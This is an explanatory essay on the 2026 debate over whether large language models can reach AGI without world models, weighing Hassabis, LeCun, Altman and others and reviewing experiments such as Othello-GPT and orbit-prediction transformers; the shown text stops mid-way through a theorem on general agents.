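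Hassabis relied on Veo for the third premise. He said it had "intuitively understood" how liquids and objects behave, in the sense that its ten- or twenty-second scenes look convincing to the human eye. He admitted that the physics was not completely accurate. Such scenes are also far shorter than a ten-year plan, so the premise was reasonable in January 2026.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that "something more" is needed, which might just be a larger model with more video to learn from. To conclude that AGI needs a breakthrough, Hassabis would have to add that more training of the present kind will not produce a good enough world model. The case for a breakthrough depends mostly on this unstated premise, and in the interview he only said which way he leaned, without arguing for it.

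His interview with Chang contains the start of an argument. According to Stellar Moments, he said that artificial training data is much harder to create for physical tasks than for digital ones, and that robots need algorithms that work more robustly with less data. If data about the physical world stays scarce, scaling may run out of it before producing a reliable model. But Veo is evidence against this argument, because Google gave it a rough grasp of physics using the present method of training a large network on a great deal of video.

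Researchers could test the missing premise by training increasingly large models on more video, without any major change in method. They could then have each model predict where a glass on a table it has never seen will end up after several different pushes. Hassabis's premise would be wrong if the errors kept shrinking until a robot could use the predictions to plan long tasks. He would be right to bet on a new idea if the errors stopped shrinking before that point, or if reducing them took more data than anyone could collect.

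### What the headlines changed

In Fortune, Kahn wrote that Hassabis had called today's AI systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. In Kantrowitz's transcript, Hassabis speaks of Einstein's general relativity and of artists like Picasso and Mozart, who created something completely new. He then says today's systems are "nowhere near that", meaning creativity of the highest kind. Kahn was probably reporting the same conversation, since his other quotations match the transcript almost word for word.

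Kahn's version has some basis, because Hassabis's definition of AGI includes that kind of creativity. A system nowhere near Einstein is nowhere near AGI in his sense. But most readers of a business magazine will take "human-level" to mean the level of an ordinary person, and Hassabis did not say that today's models were nowhere near that level. Kahn added that LeCun, the other expert in his article, "went further" than Hassabis, but left out that Hassabis had explicitly disagreed with LeCun.

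Two accounts of the CNBC podcast also made stronger claims than Hassabis did. One of them, AI CERTs' *DeepMind Bets on World Models, Questions LLM Path to AGI*, reported that he argued LLMs "cannot alone" reach human-level intelligence. This is closer to his view than Kahn's wording, but it presents as certain something he only leaned towards. The article also presented Genie as an alternative to scaling, whereas Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Google would pursue both scaling and new ideas "with maximum force".

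*DeepMind CEO Challenges OpenAI's Strategy* (2026), an article on the news site Creati.ai, presented the interview as an attack on a competitor, reporting that Hassabis considered the path favoured by companies like OpenAI insufficient for AGI. But Google was following much the same path with Gemini, and CNBC's own notes describe LLMs and world models as converging. Hassabis did criticise OpenAI that month, but for other reasons. When Kantrowitz told him that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to agree that AI had already passed AGI, Hassabis objected to turning AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain". He also suggested that a company that expected AGI soon would not bother with advertising. This argument is weak because a company might well sell advertisements to pay for the computers it needs to build AGI.

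### When he expected AGI

Minton Beddoes reminded Hassabis on the panel that a year earlier he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Later in the discussion he said AGI was five to ten years away, the range he also gave CNBC and Kantrowitz. Stellar Moments reports that he told Chang there was still a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

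These forecasts do not quite agree. Five to ten years from January 2026 means 2031 to 2036, but an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half of the probability before that range. He was probably speaking loosely and meant that AGI was likely in the early 2030s but might come sooner. In *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, the journalist Alex Heath, who also interviewed him in Davos, called him more conservative about the rate of progress than some of his peers.

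Hassabis also saw practical obstacles unrelated to what LLMs can learn. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports an interview Hassabis gave to the news outlet Semafor before travelling to Davos. He said that memory chips were in short supply, and that companies had to divide their computers between training new models and serving a growing number of users. Commercial pressure had also led laboratories to publish less of their research, which he called a shame. If AGI depends on one or two new ideas, this secrecy could delay it, because researchers can't build on work they haven't seen.

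Hassabis was not especially worried about a delay. He told Albergotti that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," because society had a lot to sort out before AGI arrived. On the panel, he said he would welcome a slightly slower pace than he had forecast, but that this would require coordination. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline to his own, but doubted that the United States and China could agree to slow down.

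## Replies from other researchers and company heads in early 2026

Hassabis and his best-known opponents argued mostly in interviews and on social media. Yann LeCun gave LLMs much less credit than Hassabis did, and Sam Altman gave them much more.

### LeCun and the dead end

LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his research on neural networks. In November 2025 he left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which builds world models. Kahn reports that LeCun told an audience in Davos, "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs". LeCun thinks language is easy compared with the physical world. AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, but nobody has a robot that does the housework or a car that drives itself everywhere.

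According to an unofficial summary of the talk, Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), LeCun gave the example of a ten-year-old who can clear a dinner table or fill a dishwasher the first time she is asked. He attributed this to her world model.

LeCun and Hassabis agree on what a world model is for. In an April lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun defined it as a predictor that an agent can use for planning. Both men also want AI systems to plan on several timescales, which LeCun called a "completely unsolved problem in AI". His example was a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller decides to fly, then to take a taxi to the airport, then to walk to the elevator, and never plans the whole trip as muscle movements.

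Hassabis and LeCun disagree about LLMs. LeCun's complaint about training on text alone doesn't apply to multimodal models such as Gemini. But according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he thinks that turning images into tokens and mixing them with text still misses most of how the physical world works. People know that a dropped bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but they can't predict every droplet, and LeCun thinks a model shouldn't try to.

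His technical reason is that a model forced to predict every detail may predict an average of the possible futures. Suppose a ball rolls towards a post and is equally likely to end up 20 centimetres to the left or right of it. If training minimises the average squared error, the best prediction is that the ball ends up at the post, even though it never does. That prediction has a squared error of 400 every time, while always predicting the same side gives an error of 0 half the time and 1,600 the other half, an average of 800. In video prediction, this averaging produces a blur. An LLM avoids it by giving a separate probability to each token in its vocabulary, but no model can list every possible video frame.

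Many modern video generators avoid the blur another way, by picking one possible outcome at random, so the ball goes cleanly left or right. LeCun answers that the results look good but fail to capture the underlying dynamics. The arithmetic doesn't establish this claim about how well the systems work, because a generator can get the wallpaper wrong and still predict the ball's path correctly. His interviewer, Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, suggested that predicting pixels could work for narrow tasks with a known starting position. LeCun said there was "absolutely no way in hell", and cited fifteen years of failed attempts to learn from natural video this way.

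This directly contradicts Hassabis's view that Veo is a step towards a world model. MuZero planned well without generating images, but that doesn't show that a system that generates them must plan badly.

LeCun also argues that LLM agents can't plan. In slides that French Tech Journal (2026) published, he wrote that they go straight from a situation to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". This is too strong, because a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts can predict that a change to a program would break something and try another, though its predictions may be poor.

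Hassabis told Emily Chang of Bloomberg, "Transformers aren't dead ends, that's clearly wrong", according to Stellar Moments. This only partly addresses LeCun's objection, which is mainly to what developers train networks to predict. Developers could train a transformer to predict something else. Hassabis had already said in December 2025 that merging language models and world models "into one big model" might produce a candidate for "proto-AGI", as quoted in The Deep View's *Demis vs. LeCun*.

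If LeCun's arguments are sound, LLMs are not enough for human-level intelligence, which Hassabis also suspects. To show that LLMs are a dead end, LeCun would also have to show that the final system won't be built around one. His example of planning a trip to Paris is slight evidence that it could be, because he accepts that language can describe some of the higher-level steps, such as taking a taxi to the airport. An LLM might plan those steps while another component handles the walking.

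### Whether "general intelligence" means anything

Hassabis and LeCun had already quarrelled in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they can't hold a large tree of possible moves in memory. He also said robots still can't do what any cat can, although computers mastered calculus decades ago.

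Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. But he argued that brains are still general, because their architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compared them to a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

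LeCun's examples show that people are much better at some things than others, which Hassabis did not deny. Hassabis has the better case on the narrow question of whether "general" can mean something, since a system can learn chess without being good at it.

But Hassabis's argument complicates his own position, because he said that AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines too. If that makes them general, they can in principle learn anything a person can, and they lack only efficiency. His case for a breakthrough then depends on the claim that, without a new idea, they would need more data and computation than anyone could supply. That may well be true, but nobody in the exchange gave the numbers needed to judge it.

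LeCun expects machines to reach human level eventually, but he dislikes the name AGI and prefers "Advanced Machine Intelligence", as he explained in a 2025 talk in Paris quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The abilities he listed in the talk were much the same as those on Hassabis's list, and included world models learned from the senses, lasting memory and hierarchical planning.

### Altman on AGI having passed

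*Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025) is an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, published on 18 December. In it, Altman proposed that everyone agree that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far, as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He wanted to talk about superintelligence instead, and suggested defining it as a system that could do a better job than any person, even one with AI help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or leader of a very large laboratory.

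Altman's reason, which he gave in the same interview, was that the term AGI is "very under-defined", according to Hiner in *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*. This is a fair complaint, but if the term is that vague, nobody can say that AGI has arrived or that it has passed.

Hassabis answered "absolutely not" when Kantrowitz put Altman's proposal to him in Davos. He objected to AGI becoming a marketing term and said it had always had a scientific definition. That claim is hard to accept when the World Economic Forum's experts set a much lower bar for AGI than he does. Fei-Fei Li of World Labs thinks AGI is already "more a marketing term than a scientific term", according to unofficial notes in Transcripts Wiki's *Dr. Fei Fei Li on World Models*.

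According to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, Altman conceded that models can't notice a gap in their knowledge, learn overnight and come back better. This is the continual learning that Hassabis says is missing. On this point, the two chief executives disagree only about whether a system without it should be called AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Gemini, later said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but he also thought that they still couldn't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs.

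Altman's definition of superintelligence also doesn't require physical skill. A system could meet that definition by running a country or a laboratory through a computer, yet fail Hassabis's test for AGI because it couldn't clear a table.

### Sutskever and the "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of the smaller company Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because more data and computation reliably gave a better model. But he expected the data to run out, and he didn't believe that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concluded that the field was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He later clarified that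 scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry over less of what they learn to new situations. They also need far more examples, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of the teenager's advantage, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have shaped how people learn them, and people learn those efficiently too. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them freely.

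The inference is plausible, but mathematics may draw on older abilities that evolution did have time to shape, such as language and a sense of space. Sutskever acknowledged that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If they do, matching people could be harder.

When Chang raised this, Hassabis replied that "we never left the age of research". The reply describes how he sees his laboratory's work and doesn't contradict Sutskever's view of what models lack. Kahn reports that in another Davos talk, Hassabis named learning from just a few examples as one of the gaps.

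But if Sutskever is right that today's networks learn inefficiently whatever the subject, world models look less like a solution, because a world model trained in the same way will have the same weakness. It might need an enormous amount of kitchen video and still do badly in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Musk and the singularity

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, went much further than Altman. In early January he said that humanity had "entered the technological singularity", which he described as a point of no return after which AI surpasses human intelligence and transforms the world (LaPresse, 2026). He pointed to exponential growth from better algorithms, chips and data. In Davos he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026).

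Hassabis told Chang that talk of the singularity was "very premature", although by May he was speaking of its "foothills" himself. Musk points to exponential growth in chips and data, which shows that models will improve quickly. He does not show that more of the same training will supply whatever they are missing, which Hassabis doubts.

Musk also has a poor record of predicting dates. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't arrive (Electrek, 2026). That is a reason to discount his forecasts, but it isn't evidence about what LLMs can learn. He doesn't always oppose Hassabis. During Hassabis's December quarrel with LeCun, Musk posted "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

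### Critics of LLMs and of world models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, took Hassabis's remarks as support. He wrote in the headline of *Sir Demis Hassabis becomes the latest* that Hassabis had joined those calling ChatGPT a dead end, but Hassabis rejected those words in Davos. Their views do overlap on hybrid systems. Marcus has argued since 2020 for "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or search, as AlphaGo did.

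Marcus's position is also milder than his headline. In December he called LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He complained that they lack world models and can't be relied on to follow instructions. For example, they make things up even when a developer tells them not to.

Others think Hassabis gives LLMs far too much credit. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems, including hierarchical planning, continual learning, generalisation and reliability, and asserts that LLMs have made "no progress on any of these". The list is close to Hassabis's, but the claim of no progress is wrong. LLMs can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, which is progress on generalisation even if they still fall well short of people.

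Li agrees with Hassabis that something is missing, and has written that world models need abilities "far beyond the reach of today's LLMs", as quoted in the University of Virginia's *Spatial Intelligence*. But she describes them as a new type of generative model, the approach that LeCun says can't work for video. People who think AI needs world models therefore disagree about how to build them, which makes it hard to say what the missing breakthrough would be.

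Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts the idea of a world model. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports her view that the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks. She says it is unclear what such a model should represent, or whether an internal representation of physical reality would produce the flexible intelligence people want from it. If people use the term that loosely, Hassabis's claim that AGI needs a world model becomes true by definition.

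Others think that prediction at scale already produces something like understanding. Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued against LeCun that a simple rule such as predicting the next token can produce great complexity when scaled up. *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an older post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that humans don't have neat world models either, only "complicated messy thought patterns" that approximate one when they work well. The post supports this with a five-year-old's answers to questions Marcus had used to test an early GPT model.

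If that is right, the absence of a tidy simulator inside an LLM proves little. The accuracy of the model's predictions and how badly they fail in unfamiliar situations matter more. A messy approximation might be good enough for advising someone on moving house but not for carrying the glasses.

### Commercial interest

Nearly everyone in this debate stood to gain if their view was accepted. Google has both language models and world models, and could gain from a shift towards the latter. LeCun's AMI Labs has about $1 billion in funding, and Li's World Labs sells the technology she recommends. SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and would benefit if ideas came to matter more than computing power.

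Short timelines suit OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing. When Altman said that AGI had whooshed by, OpenAI was planning to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and discussing a stock market listing. It was also in a "Code Red" over competition from Gemini 3. Musk made his singularity claim as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Marcus wrote that summer in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job.

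The charge of self-interest is a good reason to give less weight to a bare forecast. In terms of probability:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

In a hypothetical case, an executive has a 90% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and an 80% chance if it is not, because investors like to hear it. Someone who thought before the announcement that there was a 10% chance AGI was near should raise that estimate to about 11%.

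A statement that goes against the speaker's interest can be much more informative than one that serves it. Suppose an executive would admit to a flaw in the company's product with probability 0.5 if the flaw existed and 0.05 if it didn't. If a reader initially thought there was a 50% chance that the flaw existed, the admission should raise that to 91%. This is why Altman's concession about continual learning is stronger evidence than his remark about AGI. LeCun made a smaller concession when he said that "world model" was "quickly becoming a buzzword" (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). Hassabis's criticism of LLMs is also partly against his interest, since he was selling one, but it harms him less than it would harm Altman because Google has other products.

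A charge of financial interest doesn't show that an argument is wrong. LeCun's point about averages is correct regardless of who funds his laboratory, and so is the objection that many video generators don't predict averages.

It also doesn't show that people adopted their views for the money. LeCun was already arguing for world models in 2022, when he worked for Meta, and he told his Davos audience that his doubts about LLMs had made him unpopular at the company. Most of Hassabis's list of missing abilities goes back to his 2017 review. Both men may have chosen their projects because of what they already believed. But a belief can still be harder to give up when the evidence changes if a person's company or large research programme depends on it.

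## Experiments on world models inside language models, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether a network trained only to predict sequences builds a model of what the sequences describe. Most used small networks and simple worlds, such as a board game or a street map, where the experimenter knows the true state at every step and can check whether the network has learned it. If prediction alone doesn't produce a model even in these worlds, Hassabis has a good reason to doubt that more of the same training will give LLMs one.

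### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show which squares hold black discs and which hold white.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on such lists and called it Othello-GPT. Each square where a player can put a disc was one token, and the network learned to predict the next token. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It had not simply memorised games, since a copy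 trained without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues used probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a second, much smaller network that learns to predict some fact from the first network's internal activity, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Here, the probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. If a probe predicts correctly for games it was not trained on, the activity must contain that information.

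Always answering "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers, was wrong for at least 20%, not much better than the 27% it managed on an untrained network with random weights. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe was wrong for only 1.7% of squares on the trained network, but for about 25% on the untrained one. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might learn to work out the board from traces of the moves, without any help from the network. But the same probe did badly on the untrained network, which also contains those traces.

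Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore changed the internal board to see whether the predicted moves would change. They used the probe to find a small adjustment to the network's activity that would change the probe's reading of one square, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish its calculation from the adjusted activity, with the list of moves unchanged.

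The network's predictions changed to suit the new board, so it was using its internal board to make them. The researchers counted a mistake whenever the network missed a move that was legal on the altered board or included one that was illegal. Othello-GPT averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 for a network that ignored the change. In another thousand cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have seen it in training. It still averaged only 0.06 mistakes per position, compared with 2.59 if it had ignored the change.

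A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a simple linear probe works if it labels discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The first team's linear probes had failed because they labeled discs as black or white. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a world model.

The Othello result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the state of the board with up to 99% accuracy. LLMs trained on text also contain some spatial information. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark found that projecting a model's internal activity onto a suitable plane produces a rough map of the world.

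These studies are good evidence against the claim that next-token predictors learn only which tokens tend to occur together. But Othello is a simple setting, with 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information, and Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games. The map of the world is a world model only in the sense of an internal representation. A network may encode where Paris is without being able to predict the result of an action there, such as taking the wrong train.

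### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that counting legal moves is too easy a test of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, the columns stay open for almost the entire game, so a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time without any information about the board.

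The researchers then tried a more realistic case, using the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They generated directions between these points, such as "north, east, east", on a map with 4,580 intersections, and trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction. They trained one on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and a third on random wandering.

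All three networks had learned the map, judging by the usual measures. The next turn they predicted was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their internal activity in more than 90% of cases. Given two points it had not seen paired before, the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between them 97% of the time.

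The new test checks whether the network treats two routes as ending at the same place when they do. Suppose two taxis in a regular street grid leave one corner for the same destination. One drives a block east and then a block north, while the other drives a block north and then a block east. Both reach the same corner, where the same streets are open to them, so a network with a coherent map must allow the same continuations after "east, north" as after "north, east".

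Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. Suppose two routes end at the same corner, and the network gives a left turn a probability of 5% after the first route and 0.2% after the second. The turn counts as allowed after only one of the routes, so the network fails the test for this pair. A companion test uses two different corners. If a driver can go north for three blocks from one corner but only two from the other, the network should allow "north, north, north" only from the first.

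The researchers also introduced detours. At each step, with a certain probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, and the network had to continue from there. They made sure the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the results for all three networks.

| Training routes | Passed the same-corner test | Valid trips, no detours | Detour at 10% of turns | Detour at 50% of turns |
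|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 50% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Even a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first network's valid trips from 99% to 69%. Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by the third network's routes. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others needed flyovers to cross the streets below. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so random slips alone do not explain the distorted streets.

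The same-corner test is harsh in one respect, because it counts a failure when a turn's probability is just above the cutoff after one route and just below it after the other, such as 1.1% and 0.9%. The detours are better evidence because they don't depend on that cutoff. They also resemble what happens to an agent in the real world, such as a robot that pushes a glass a little too hard and has to continue from a position it did not intend.

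But the last row of the table complicates any general conclusion about next-token prediction. The network trained on random wandering had the same objective as the others, and it still completed 97% of trips when half its turns went wrong. It was larger than the first network and had far more data, but the variety of its routes is a more likely explanation, because a network that has seen only efficient routes has little information about the streets off them. The network trained with simulated traffic was just as large and also had more data than the first, yet it did slightly worse than the first.

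Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed their tests and coped when moves were forced on it, while the copy trained on championship games did badly on the tests and broke down when moves were forced. Experts rarely make terrible moves, so records of their games show little of what happens after one. If written text is more like championship play, because people seldom write down the results of pointless actions, an LLM may have a similar gap. More data about failed and unusual actions might then help as much as a new model design.

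The researchers also gave eight LLMs of the time simple logic puzzles about seating three people in three seats, where each clue ruled out some arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, GPT-4 allowed the same further statements for both only 21% of the time. The best of the eight did so 53% of the time. All of these LLMs are now several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

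### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covered falling apples and the tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned the underlying law.

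They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of planetary positions. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions of the next position were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in the true values a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.)

The researchers tested what the network would learn next, rather than looking inside it with a probe. A few examples are compatible with many rules, so the rule a learner picks depends on what it has learned before. For example, someone who understands gravity and sees the force on a planet at a few points can work out the force everywhere else, but someone who has only memorised the shapes of orbits could draw almost any curve through those points.

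The researchers made 100 small sets of examples in which the right answer was always a simple function of the true state, meaning the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They retrained a separate copy of the network on each set and examined its predictions for new cases. If the network relied on the true state, it should have made similar predictions for similar states. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

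The researchers then retrained the network to predict the force itself, which according to Newton is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. The team used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of predictions, and ran it on five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each sample, and all five were wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), so it did not depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple learner that had access to the true states, so the method was capable of finding it.

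An experiment with Othello suggests how a network can predict well without the right model. Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to predict the state of the board. The predicted boards often had mistakes, but the wrong boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true ones. A network that only has to predict legal moves can confuse boards that allow the same moves and still predict correctly.

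This doesn't contradict the earlier work on Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues measured what a probe could extract from the network, while the later study measured what the network relied on when it learned something new. Earlier training also helped the network learn new tasks, even if it hadn't learned a complete representation of the board. A transformer already trained on Othello learned to tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights.

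### Whether the result applies to large models

The main objection to the orbit experiment is that it may be weak evidence about frontier LLMs. The network was tiny by current standards and was trained only on coordinates. Deriving the law of gravitation from such data took someone of Newton's ability, so the network's failure to do so is not very surprising. An LLM is trained on physics textbooks and can state the law when asked. The experiment proves that a network can predict accurately without having the right model, but it does not prove that a larger network trained on broader data would also lack one.

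Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three leading models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not retrain these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the true force given at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The researchers labeled the force an "outcome" in the prompt and did not explain what it was. Most of the predictions were poor.

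The task is easy for anyone who recognises the pattern. If the outcome is a gravitational force, then the outcome times the squared distance between the sun and the planet is the same everywhere on the orbit. In the researchers' sample prompt, the sun is at the origin, and the outcome is 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance there is about 728.3, so the constant is about 0.0212. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, so the missing outcome should be about 0.0212 / 656.5 = 0.0000323.

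Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so they failed at applying it. They may not have identified the numbers as forces, or they may have done so but had trouble repeating the same calculation for hundreds of positions. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. It also covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three. The result fits Hassabis's complaint that models do not apply their knowledge consistently, but it is weak evidence that they lack a world model.

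### Changing what the orbit network sees

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the set-up of the orbit experiment, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. An untrained network has no information that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours, and must learn this from the data. After training, the best linear estimate of the true coordinates from the network's token representations had an R² of only 0.86. The network placed nearby points so inaccurately that it could not have calculated distances well, and the inverse-square law depends on distance.

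In Liu and colleagues' smaller experiments, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled. With 7,000 bins, the gains from adding data shrank as the dataset grew.

The team then gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made the predictions worse. Small errors built up as the network fed its own predictions back in, and the predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew off into space. The team fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from slightly wrong ones. Random wandering had given the taxi network a similar advantage. With the right amount of noise, the new network predicted orbits better than the one that used bins.

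With the last 100 positions as input, the model still did not learn Newton's law. Probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less precisely (about 0.9). It had learned a Keplerian method, fitting a curve to the past orbit and extending it. When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less clearly. Two positions a short time apart show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to apply Newton's law but gives little of the orbit to fit a curve to.

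The network that fitted ellipses also made more accurate predictions, because a curve drawn through 100 points is less sensitive to noise. More training on prediction would therefore have been unlikely to make it learn Newton's law. Training on data in which ellipses fail, such as the path of a planet disturbed by a passing star, might have done so, but the team did not try this. The team suspects, but did not test, that a network that had learned Newton's law would do better in situations unlike its training data.

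Both sides of the argument over scaling can use this result. The original network did not learn a good map of space from twenty billion tokens of data, but it did after modest design changes. This favours Hassabis's view that more data alone may not be enough. However, the modified network was still an ordinary transformer, not a new kind of AI. The researchers could choose the right changes because they already knew Newton's law. An LLM that could see only its last two tokens would be useless, and nobody knows in advance how many past moments matter when a robot tidies a kitchen.

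### A theorem about capable agents

Hassabis's argument in Davos assumed that long-term planning needs a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proved a version of this claim. Their theorem concerns agents that can achieve many different goals, each a series of steps such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger". It shows that anyone who can observe which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can calculate how the agent's world works.

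Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be the estimate calculated from the agent's behaviour. If the agent can handle goals of up to n steps, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 with goals of 11 steps, 0.07 with 101 steps and 0.02 with 1,001 steps. An agent that is competent at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model.

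The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will push a plastic cup from the same spot on a table ten times, putting it back after each push. Before it starts, it has to press one of two buttons. The red button commits it to the goal that the cup falls off at most r times, and the green button to more than r times. The researcher doesn't tell the robot how likely the cup is to fall, and only watches which button it presses as r changes.

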